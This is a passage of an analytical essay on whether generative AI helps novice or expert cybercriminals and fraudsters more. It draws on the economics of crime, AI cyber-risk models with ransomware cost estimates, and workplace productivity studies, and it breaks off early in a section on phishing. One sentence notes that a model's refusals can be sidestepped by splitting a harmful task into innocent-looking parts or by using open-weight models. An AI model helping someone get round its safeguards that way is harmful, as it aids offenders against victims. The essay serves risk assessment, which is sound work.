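# Whether generative AI does more for unskilled or for expert bad actors

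## How to compare what novices and experts gain

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It describes two ways in which AI could strengthen human attackers, in addition to new threats from autonomous AI systems. "Capability uplift" means that AI improves people's skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" means that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Capability uplift matters most for people who could do little harm before, while throughput uplift matters most for people who could already do harm.

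Uplift, used without an adjective, is the difference between what a person can do with access to AI and what the same person can do with only other resources, such as search engines and manuals. A novice is a person without training or experience in the task, and an expert is a person or group already able to do it without AI. Both terms are relative to the task, so a gifted hacker is a novice in a biology laboratory. Studies of ordinary work often find skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones and so narrows the gap between them.

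The comparison also depends on whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent carries out a sequence of actions itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A novice with a chatbot still has to recognise wrong answers, type the commands and cope when something breaks, but an agent takes over much of that. Experts can already do those things, so an agent mostly saves them time by letting one person keep several jobs running at once.

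"Who gains more" can mean three things. It can mean who gains more relative to what they could do before, in which case an amateur whose takings triple gains more than a gang whose takings rise by a third. It can mean who gains more in absolute terms, which is probably the gang, because a third of a large sum is more than twice a small one. Or it can mean whose gain adds more harm to the world, which depends on how much each person gains, how many people each group contains, and how many more join it once AI is available.

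Experiments are mainly useful for the proportional and absolute readings. A trial that gives AI to some participants and withholds it from others can measure how much better the first group does, but it cannot show how many people would have taken up the activity on their own, because the researchers recruited the participants. Estimating that number requires some account of why people offend.

### The offender's decision

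Gary Becker gave the standard economic account of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. If an offence brings income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to a fine of f, then expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U turns money into satisfaction. On this view, people who turn to crime differ from others in their benefits and costs, and need not have unusual motives.

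Becker's essay uses this to derive a supply of offences, much like the supply of any good. Offences fall when p or f rises, or when legal work pays better. Ehrlich (1973), in *Participation in Illegitimate Activities*, developed the idea into a model of who takes part in crime. He held people's preferences fixed and examined how much of illegal behaviour their opportunities can explain. His later survey, *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (1996), gives the net return from an offence, in its simplest form, as the loot minus the direct costs of getting it, the legal wage forgone, and the chance of conviction times the penalty.

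For a year of online crime one can spell out the loot in more detail. A person offends when

n × q × L × k − c − p × F > w

Here n is the number of attempts in a year, q is the chance that each succeeds, and L is the victim's loss from a successful one. The offender keeps a share k after cash-out, the step that turns stolen access, data or payments into money the offender can spend. The offender's costs are c, the chance of punishment is p, the cost of that punishment to the offender is F, and w is what the same person could earn legally in the year.

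The inequality leaves out scruples. Ehrlich accounts for them by assuming that each person requires a minimum net return before entering crime, and that this minimum varies across the population. A higher return would therefore increase the total number of offences even if active offenders didn't respond to it, because it would exceed some people's minimum for the first time. The number of people AI draws into crime thus depends on how many had a minimum just above the return available before AI, which nobody can observe directly.

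Multiplying p by F also assumes that offenders are indifferent to risk. Becker reports a common opinion among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. In his framework, that is true only if offenders like risk. If they do, a tool that helps them avoid identification will attract more of them than p × F would suggest.

### Which terms AI can change

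AI can plausibly raise n, q and L and lower c and p, but its effects differ from person to person. A novice is usually limited by q, the chance of success. For someone who has never broken into a network, q is close to zero, so more attempts are worth nothing and the left side of the inequality is just a cost. Help that raises q to a few per cent can make a hopeless venture profitable. An established gang already has a respectable q and is more often limited by the hours in the week, which restrict n.

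*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) lists three changes in the economics of an additional attack. First, attackers can hand control of a running operation to an AI system and so need fewer people to supervise it, which lowers c and frees time for a larger n. Second, many more individuals become able to attack. Third, AI can disguise the traces investigators use to identify a culprit, such as an attacker's working hours or way of naming files, which lowers p. This third change should matter most to people who had held back for fear of arrest or retaliation, and there is no particular reason to think they are all unskilled.

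Attacks still cost money, however, because agents need computing power. Access to the best models is also uneven. According to *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, medium-term cyber risk to the financial system depends on who has the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what the economic incentives are. A gang with money is better placed to get the tools and computing power than a teenager with a free account.

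Even a modest fall in the cost of an attack can make defence much harder. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack with cost c and benefit b stops being profitable once the defender blocks more than a share 1 − c/b of attempts. In an invented example where an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $1,000, the defender must block more than 99 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to $5, that threshold rises to 99.5 per cent, so the defender can let through only half as many attempts as before. The condition omits punishment and legal earnings, so it is a cruder test than the one above, but it shows why small savings matter for cheap, repeated attacks.

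Help from AI changes the other terms less. It may raise k somewhat, for instance by drafting messages to a victim who is negotiating a ransom, but cashing out still requires bank accounts, intermediaries and other criminals who take a cut. Courts and legislatures decide most of F. Legal earnings w may well shift as AI changes the labour market, but that effect is separate from any help AI gives in committing a crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) argues that technical skill is already a marginal ingredient of cybercrime. If so, better technical help may not ease the binding constraint.

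The same improvement can have quite different effects at different levels of skill. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attacks on future mobile networks, with an attacker's gross payoff growing with the square of capability. The attacker also pays a fixed cost of development and an expected cost of being traced, and stays out if these exceed the payoff. An attacker with ten times the capability of an otherwise identical one therefore has a gross payoff a hundred times larger. If AI raises the capability of both by 20 per cent, both gross payoffs rise by 44 per cent, but the stronger attacker's absolute gain is a hundred times larger. Yet the weaker attacker may be the one that changes its behaviour, if the increase is enough to cover its costs.

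In the same model, tighter defences make existing routes worthwhile for fewer attackers, but they also make a new route that bypasses them relatively more valuable to any highly capable attacker who remains. A measure that deters novices may therefore give experts more reason to innovate, and AI that makes innovation easier would strengthen that reason.

### Adding up the harm

The harm a group does is the number of offenders in it times what each does in a year, and total harm is the sum over groups:

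total harm = sum over skill groups of (number of offenders × n × q × L)

This contains L rather than L × k because a victim's loss counts in full whether or not the offender pockets it. The terms k, c, p, F and w do not appear because they affect harm through people's decisions about whether to offend and how much.

AI's effect on harm can be divided into two parts. The entry effect is the change in harm from more people taking up an offence, and the output effect is the change from existing offenders doing more or doing it better. These correspond roughly to what Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift and throughput uplift. The match is not exact because a gang that acquires a new skill and goes after bigger victims has had a capability uplift, although nobody new has taken up the offence.

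An invented example shows how the sum works. Suppose that in a year 1,000 novices cause $2,000 of harm each and 20 experts cause $5 million each. AI then doubles the number of novices and triples the harm each one causes, while it raises the harm each expert causes by 30 per cent and adds no new experts.

| Invented example | Harm before AI | Harm with AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 × $2,000 = $2 million | 2,000 × $6,000 = $12 million | $10 million |
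| Experts | 20 × $5 million = $100 million | 20 × $6.5 million = $130 million | $30 million |

A researcher who measured individual performance would report strong skill-levelling here, because each novice gains 200 per cent and each expert 30 per cent. But each novice adds $4,000 of harm, while each expert adds $1.5 million. Experts account for three quarters of the added harm, even though harm per novice triples and the number of novices doubles. For novices to add as much harm as experts, their total harm would have to grow sixteenfold, from $2 million to $32 million.

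Of the $10 million that novices add, doubling their number alone would have produced $2 million and tripling their output alone would have produced $4 million. The remaining $4 million is what the tool adds to the newcomers' output. Because entry and output multiply each other, a study that measures one while holding the other fixed will miss part of the total.

The example favors the case for novices by assuming that every newcomer does as much damage as the offenders who were already there. Ehrlich points out that targets are limited in any given market, so offenders take the most rewarding first and leave poorer ones for late arrivals. Potential victims also respond to a higher crime rate by spending more on protection, which raises offenders' costs. Because of both effects, doubling the number of novices would less than double the harm, at least where novices compete for the same targets.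 Phishing is the obvious case, since anyone can enter and messages cost almost nothing to send.

The example also favours experts in another, more important way. It assumes that they start out causing fifty times as much harm as novices, so each percentage point added to expert harm weighs as much as fifty added to novice harm. With the same uplifts, sixfold for novices as a group and 30 per cent for experts, novices add more harm than experts if they caused more than about 6 per cent of the total before AI. Anyone applying the calculation to a real offence therefore needs to know how much of the harm each group was causing before AI. For some kinds of fraud, small operators may well have caused far more than 6 per cent.

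### When novices add more

Even if the starting shares favour the experts, novices can still gain more from AI if the experts have hit a bottleneck, meaning a step that limits the whole operation so that help with the other steps adds little. For example, a gang might be able to break into more companies than it can extort, because it has only two people able to negotiate or only one reliable way to launder the money. An AI system that finds more victims does little for such a gang. In the invented example, the novices add more than the experts if AI raises the experts' output by less than 10 per cent, or $10 million.

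Novices face bottlenecks too, often the same ones as experts. An amateur who can now write working malware but has nowhere to send the money still cannot profit from it. The reversal therefore requires AI to ease the step that limits novices without easing the one that limits experts.

The answer can also reverse when a single novice is able to cause very large harm. If each of the 2,000 novices in the example also had a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 million disaster during the year, we would expect two disasters. These would add $20 million in harm and bring the novices level with the experts. Nearly all of the novices would look as harmless as before, so a survey of typical novices would probably miss the risk.

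Computer worms are one route to that kind of harm because they copy themselves from machine to machine, so the damage no longer depends on how many hours the author puts in. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated what would happen if an AI capability relevant to worms became widely available. By their median estimate, this would roughly triple the chance that a worm does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate of expected annual damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, but losses that large would far outweigh any difference between the average novice and the average gang.

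The same problem is more acute in biology, because few people would want to cause mass death and one of them might be enough. The inequality also has to be read differently there, because such a person is not after money. Ehrlich covers crimes with no material payoff by treating the net return as negative, a net loss that the offender accepts in order to commit the crime. AI that saves time or expense makes that loss smaller. Who then acts depends on how many people have the motive and how large a loss they were already willing to accept, and the distribution of legal wages is little help in estimating either.

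### Risk models that fill in the terms

Two research groups have tried to replace invented numbers with estimates, at least for hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that certain stages of an advanced attack have always required so much time, money or expertise that only well-resourced groups could attempt it. Finding a previously unknown flaw in software, for instance, can take an expert months. They argue that the main danger from AI is that it could make those stages far less demanding. They propose tracking these requirements the way statisticians track inflation, using a "basket" of typical attacks and updating the estimates for each stage as AI improves.

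To find out which stages of an attack are expensive, the study examined thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage (2010), the WannaCry ransomware (2017) and the SolarWinds espionage campaign (2020). Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the working days and direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The study converts days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counts any stage that makes up at least 10 per cent of the total cost as a bottleneck.

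Weaponisation, the preparation of malicious software and other tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took about 36 per cent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19 per cent. Installing the software on the victim's system took only 3 per cent. These shares limit how much a skilled attacker can gain from AI help with one stage. If weaponisation took no resources, an average attack would need 64 per cent of what it did before, so the same resources would cover about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance took none either, they would cover about 2.2 times as many. An increase of that size is far from revolutionary for one gang, but if the gang already does a lot of harm, it is more than enough to outweigh the novices in the example.

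The survey cannot show how much effort the same attack would take a novice. An expert may need three weeks to write a piece of malware that a beginner could not write at all without AI. Comparing the two groups would require separate estimates for each, and Rodriguez and colleagues have made them only for experts. They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a current model at the time, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. They judged in early 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale.

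SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has come closer to the full harm sum. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They do this for nine scenarios and sort the attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC) from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level, OC1, is a lone amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is a syndicate of around ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

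In the scenario they document most fully, OC3 gangs attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks up the victim's data until the victim pays. The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

| Ransomware baseline of Murray and colleagues | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
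| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With a 6.4 per cent chance of success, the most likely values give 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million of harm a year. To get the count of ten gangs, Murray and colleagues start with an assumed 700 affiliates who rent ransomware from its operators, then keep only those that work as ten-person groups, pursue companies of the right size, both steal and lock data, and get in through a software flaw. Each fraction is a rough guess, so the plausible range runs from one gang to forty.

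These figures can be put into the offender's inequality. A victim loses about $815,000 in all, of which $165,000 is ransom, so k is around a fifth before anyone else takes a share. The rest is downtime and repair costs, from which nobody gains. Each gang collects about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 a member. After the ransomware operator's cut of roughly 20 per cent and other expenses, Murray and colleagues put a member's return at perhaps $150,000. They compare this with a salary of $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. To deter such a professional, the risk of punishment and any distaste for the work would have to outweigh the $120,000 difference. They consider the same return unexceptional for a specialist in Western Europe or the United States.

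AI may draw skilled people into crime as well as novices. Many skilled people stay out of crime because legal work pays them well, but some might join a gang if an AI tool doubled its income. One such recruit could add more harm than hundreds of amateurs.

Murray and colleagues estimate that a ten-member gang spends about five person-days on each attack, counting failures, and has six members on active operations. In theory, that allows six attacks a week. They halve this because members wait for one another and a group of ten can only manage so much at once, which gives a practical ceiling of about 150 attacks a year. Past cases suggested about 350, and they settled on 200. Attempts per actor is never the factor that changes most in any of their scenarios, even though an AI agent could take over some of the manual work. The estimators' reasons include a lack of infrastructure and the extra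 police attention that more attacks bring.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve specified tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered as five different expert personas. Murray and colleagues report three kinds of uplift: efficacy uplift, a higher chance that an attack succeeds; volume uplift, a larger number of attacks, whether from new actors or busier ones; and target uplift, the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. Volume uplift combines the number of actors with the number of attempts each makes, so measuring the entry effect requires the actor count itself. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts raised the most likely number of gangs from 10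 to about 12 with the AI of late 2025, and to about 18 with a system that could solve everything in the benchmarks.

Because the model multiplies its factors, Murray and colleagues can also divide growth among them without the leftover seen in the invented example. They take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, and assign each factor the logarithm of its own multiplier. For the novices above, whose numbers doubled and whose individual output tripled, this method attributes about 39 per cent of the sixfold growth to entry and 61 per cent to output.

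With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by OC1 amateurs, which is consistent with skill-levelling, but the other scenarios showed no clear relation between an attacker's level and the size of the uplift. Murray and colleagues conclude that AI did not consistently favour low-level or high-level attackers. In the ransomware scenarios, more gangs attacked small firms and the number attacking large ones barely changed, so these scenarios gave no sign that AI moved gangs up to larger companies.

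There are good reasons to be cautious about the phishing result. It is a multiple of that scenario's own baseline, so it shows the proportional increase in harm but not the absolute increase. It also relies on benchmarks of hacking skill, none of which measures how well a system deceives people. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce harm, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the reduction looks partly like an artefact. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which by itself lowered the averages. In the one scenario where both human experts and the language model gave estimates, the humans predicted far larger increases in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

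Their calculations also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. But the estimated harm from one very destructive attacker is probably too low in all nine scenarios, because the experts give a mean and a range, and people are bad at allowing for extreme events when they think about a mean.

Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled trials that compare success rates with and without AI. Such trials are expensive, and for some attackers they are impossible, since nobody can recruit a state espionage team and assign half of it to work without AI. Volunteers without experience are much easier to find. Measurements of uplift are therefore likely to be most plentiful for novices and scarcest for the attackers who add most of the harm, at least in the invented example.

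## The customer-support study and the workplace results that disagree

Researchers can compare novices and experts more easily in lawful work than in crime, because employers record what each person produces. The best-known comparison is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). They studied 5,172 technical support workers at a large American software company. Most were in the Philippines and used text chat to answer questions from small business owners in the United States.

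The company gave some of the workers a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and workers could edit or ignore them.

The rollout ran mainly from autumn 2020 to early 2021. Every user first had to attend a three-hour training session that only two people could teach, so members of the same team got the tool at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in a worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers without it. Managers chose the order, which could have favoured stronger workers. But the gain was no smaller when the researchers used the date a worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own date. An earlier pilot that randomly assigned the tool among about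 50 workers gave similar results.

On average, workers solved 15 per cent more problems per hour, up from 1.97 to about 2.27. Almost all of the gain came from finishing chats sooner and handling more of them at once, because the share of chats that ended in a solution barely changed.

Gains varied widely around the average. The researchers ranked workers by their speed, success rate and customer ratings before the tool arrived. With the tool, the lowest fifth solved 0.5 more problems per hour, a gain of 36 per cent, while the highest fifth showed no significant change. Experience had a separate effect. Workers with less than a month in the job gained 0.7 problems per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. New hires who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach. The best workers' success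 rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

Novices therefore gained more than experts in both proportional and absolute terms, partly because the initial gap between them was small. The weakest fifth gained 0.5 problems per hour, or 36 per cent, which implies that they started at about 1.4, roughly 70 per cent of the average worker's rate. By contrast, a ransomware gang may do thousands of times as much damage as an amateur.

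### How the tool passed on skill

The tool's makers trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that it spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. Much of a good support worker's skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and hard to put into words, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a solution. A model can learn this from examples. The best workers had little to gain from suggestions based on their own habits, and may have accepted adequate ones where they would once have written something better.

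Several findings support this explanation. The messages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers were more alike with the tool, with a similarity of 0.61 compared with 0.55 without it, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is a sizeable change, given that a high-skilled worker's own messages before and after the rollout scored only 0.67. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely gained close to 25 per cent, and those who followed them least gained 10 per cent, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

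The workers also kept some of the skill. When the software broke down, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before the rollout. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely showed this benefit. Breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. But if offenders learn in the same way, cutting off their access will not undo all their gains.

The tool saved the most time on moderately uncommon problems, where it cut chat length by 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the most common and 11 per cent for the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle the common problems, and the tool had been trained on few examples of the rare ones. The benefit therefore depends on how much better the AI is than its user at the particular problem.

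This principle should hold for crime too, but the data the tool learned from is harder to reproduce. The company had a huge archive of conversations and knew how they had turned out. Successful offenders seldom publish their methods, let alone a record of which attempts failed, so a general chatbot has probably had much less to learn from.

Skill-levelling also occurs outside this company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments in professional writing, legal exams, programming and management consulting in which weaker performers made most of the gains. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, compares its results directly with the American study and offers some evidence that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

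### Studies in which the stronger performers gained more

A trial among small business owners in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. They randomly gave each owner either a standard business guide or unlimited access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits four times over two months.

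The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, performance fell by the equivalent of nearly 10 per cent of revenue or profit. Among those above the median it rose by about 15 per cent, although the evidence for that rise is weak. The difference between the two groups is more certain, at 0.27 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48).

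The researchers have changed their minds about the reason. In the 2024 draft, they thought struggling owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, points instead to which advice the owners chose to implement, and concludes that neither their questions nor the AI's answers explain the difference. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the researchers' article for managers, says weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice. The AI adviser offered three to five suggestions per question, so an owner had to choose among them, and then might wait weeks to see whether sales improved. A support worker got one or two suggested sentences and saw the customer's reaction within minutes.

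Software offers more evidence that experience helps people use AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people share software projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced programmers.

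Daniotti and colleagues estimated the benefit by comparing each American programmer's output at different times. An increase in AI use from zero to 29 per cent was associated with a 3.6 per cent rise in contributions. The rise was 6.2 per cent for senior programmers, while early-career programmers showed no statistically significant change. The researchers suggest that senior programmers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, and the number of contributions is a crude measure that leaves out quality. Errors in detecting AI-written code also make the estimates too low.

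Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, has studied the agent in Cursor, a programming tool. According to a summary on Plushcap, organisations accepted 39 per cent more batches of code into their projects after the agent arrived. Programmers accepted 6 per cent more of the agent's work for each standard deviation of experience. LeadDev reported that more experienced programmers were also more likely to ask it for a plan before any code. Their higher acceptance rate suggests that they give better instructions or judge the results with more confidence, but it doesn't measure how much more they produced.

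### What experienced programmers gain

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in large projects they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, pointed out that 44 per cent of them had never used Cursor, the main tool in the study, before the trial.

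No novices took part, so the trial cannot show whether novices or experts gain more. Its result fits the principle from the support study, since these programmers already knew most of what they could have learned from the AI. The slowdown has probably disappeared. With tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that returning participants took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and that new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI may help most.

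Other methods give larger estimates but weaker evidence. An analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff suggested that an agent made assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest increases in value.

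A gain at one stage of the work may also shrink before it reaches the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 programmers as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Together the tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. The study compared adopters with similar programmers from a year earlier rather than assigning the tools at random. The percentage gains were larger among less active programmers.

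Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and later human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of their formula shows how tight this limit can be. If X is the AI-assisted input, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, output is

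Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If X then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output never rises above 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any human bottleneck with an elasticity this low caps the gain. In crime, cash-out could be such a bottleneck.

Literature reviews report similar results. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Fruits and Stout that puts most gains on individual tasks at 15 to 50 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 programmers whose individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. A novice who leaves that checking to others may seem to gain more than the organisation as a whole.

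### Newcomers to lawful business

All these studies measure people who were already doing the work. The nearest lawful counterpart to the entry effect is starting a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined registrations of more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found a substantial rise after the release of ChatGPT, driven entirely by small firms and first-time founders. Founders had less experience and smaller teams than before. But the rise was concentrated in places where people already had skills relevant to AI, so founders who were new to business were not necessarily unskilled.

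More entrants do not necessarily produce many more successes. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that teams' share of the highest-ranked outcomes increased after generative AI arrived, even though it brought in more people working alone. Demirer and colleagues also found that the overall number of new applications in four software marketplaces increased from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience.

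AI may also increase the number of bad actors by making beginners less likely to quit. In the support study, workers with less than six months' experience were about 40 per cent less likely to quit if they had the tool. The company may have given it first to people it expected to stay, so this is weaker evidence than the productivity results. Still, anything that spares beginners early failures could also keep more of them in crime.

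### AI that advises and AI that acts

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, offer a theory that could reconcile some of these findings. In their model, people with different amounts of knowledge face problems of varying difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, which takes up that person's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and save the experts for problems that others cannot solve.

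It matters whether AI only advises or also does the work. Suppose a novice can solve 20 of every 100 problems, an AI system 60 and an expert 90, and that asking the AI takes no time. If the AI can only give advice, the novice goes from 20 to 60 and the expert stays at 90.

Now suppose the AI can work alone and pass on what it cannot solve. An expert who used to handle 100 problems a year needs only a tenth as long for each one the AI passes on, so they can handle 1,000 a year. The AI passes on 40 in every 100, so together they can take on 2,500 problems and solve 2,250. The AI alone would have solved 1,500 of these, so the expert now adds 750 solutions a year, up from 90. The novice adds none, because the AI can solve everything the novice can.

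In the full model, prices and wages adjust too. Advice-only AI benefits the least knowledgeable most because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their routine work. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it to apply their expertise on a larger scale. It leaves the least knowledgeable worse off if it knows only about as much as an ordinary worker, but they gain as well if it knows as much as the people who used to help them. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI.

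| Study | Role of the AI | Who benefited more | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Advice | Weaker and newer workers | Good |
| Otis and colleagues | Advice | Owners already doing well | Poor |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly suggested code, in data up to 2024 | Senior programmers | Poor |
| Sarkar | Agent | Experienced programmers, judged by acceptance of its code | Good, but output by experience unknown |
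| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete, then agents | Less active programmers, in percentage terms | Poor for percentages, unclear for absolute gains |

The theory therefore fits the support study but fits poorly with two other cases in which AI mostly gave advice. A likely reason is that the model leaves out bad advice that sounds convincing. A person in Kenya or on GitHub may need expertise to tell whether the AI has solved the problem. Demirer and colleagues' result is a less serious challenge to the theory, since an inactive programmer may be highly skilled and a large percentage of a small output may still be small.

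The theory needs another change to apply to crime. A worker can lose out to autonomous AI because an employer no longer needs them, but an offender working alone has no employer and keeps whatever the agent brings in. In the example, a novice with an agent could solve 60 of every 100 problems attempted, just as with good advice, and attempt far more of them. But anyone else with the same agent could do the same, and competition for victims would reduce the return. Experts could still solve another 30 problems in every 100 that the agent cannot.

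That advantage lasts only while experts know things that AI does not. Ide and Talamàs cite a textbook example by Pancs (2018) in which machines that match the most capable humans eliminate inequality in earnings from work.

### What an unskilled offender may lack

The support workers had a good deal of help besides the AI, and their company had every reason to want them to succeed.

| | Novice in customer support | Unskilled offender |
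|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | The company chose and trained its workers | Anyone can try, and many must teach themselves |
| Supervision | A manager met each worker every week | Often none, unless a partner or criminal community provides it |
| Feedback | Customers replied within minutes | Quick when a victim answers or a program fails, slow in a laboratory |
| Cost of mistakes | Usually an unhappy customer | Almost nothing for an ignored email, but possibly arrest for a careless intrusion |
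| The tool | Trained for the job, and gave no suggestion where it lacked data | A general model that may refuse or give a wrong answer with confidence |

An offender does not lack all of these in every kind of crime. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages gets plenty of feedback and can afford to fail nearly every time. Refusal, in which a model declines a request it judges harmful, matters less to someone who can break the task into innocent-looking parts or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. If the workplace findings carry over to crime, they lead to several predictions:

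- Skill-levelling should be strongest in written fraud, which resembles customer support in its short exchanges and its need for fluent language. The support tool improved the English of workers in the Philippines more than that of workers in the United States. If practised fraudsters increase their takings by as large a percentage as beginners do, this prediction is wrong.
- In hacking, a novice with a chatbot should often get stuck on errors that an expert would recognise. An agent should carry more novices through simple attacks, while skilled hackers use it to run more operations and gain more in absolute terms. Trials such as RAND's can test parts of this.
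- Beginners who learn from other offenders should gain more from AI than those who work alone, because the others can correct bad advice.
- AI should improve novices' written answers about biology more than their results at the bench, where feedback is slow and much of the skill is in the hands.
- Attempts should grow faster than completed, profitable crimes wherever cash-out still depends on people. Losses that rise as steeply as attempts would suggest that the bottleneck has eased or was never there.
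- Many of the new offenders should be small operators, with the largest takings still going to established groups. A run of very large crimes by people with no previous skill would contradict this.
- Offenders should often misjudge how much AI helps them. If METR's experienced programmers could mistake a 19 per cent slowdown for a 20 per cent speed-up, a boast on a criminal forum is poor evidence of uplift.

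## Fraud by email, chat and romance

If written fraud works like customer support, AI should help beginners a great deal. Whether beginners make much money from it, and whether victims lose more, depends on how many other people have the same help.

### Why easy fraud pays badly

In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give up a password. It takes only basic computer skills and costs little, so it looks like easy money. Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* that phishing pays badly because it is so easy to start. New people keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could have earned doing something else.

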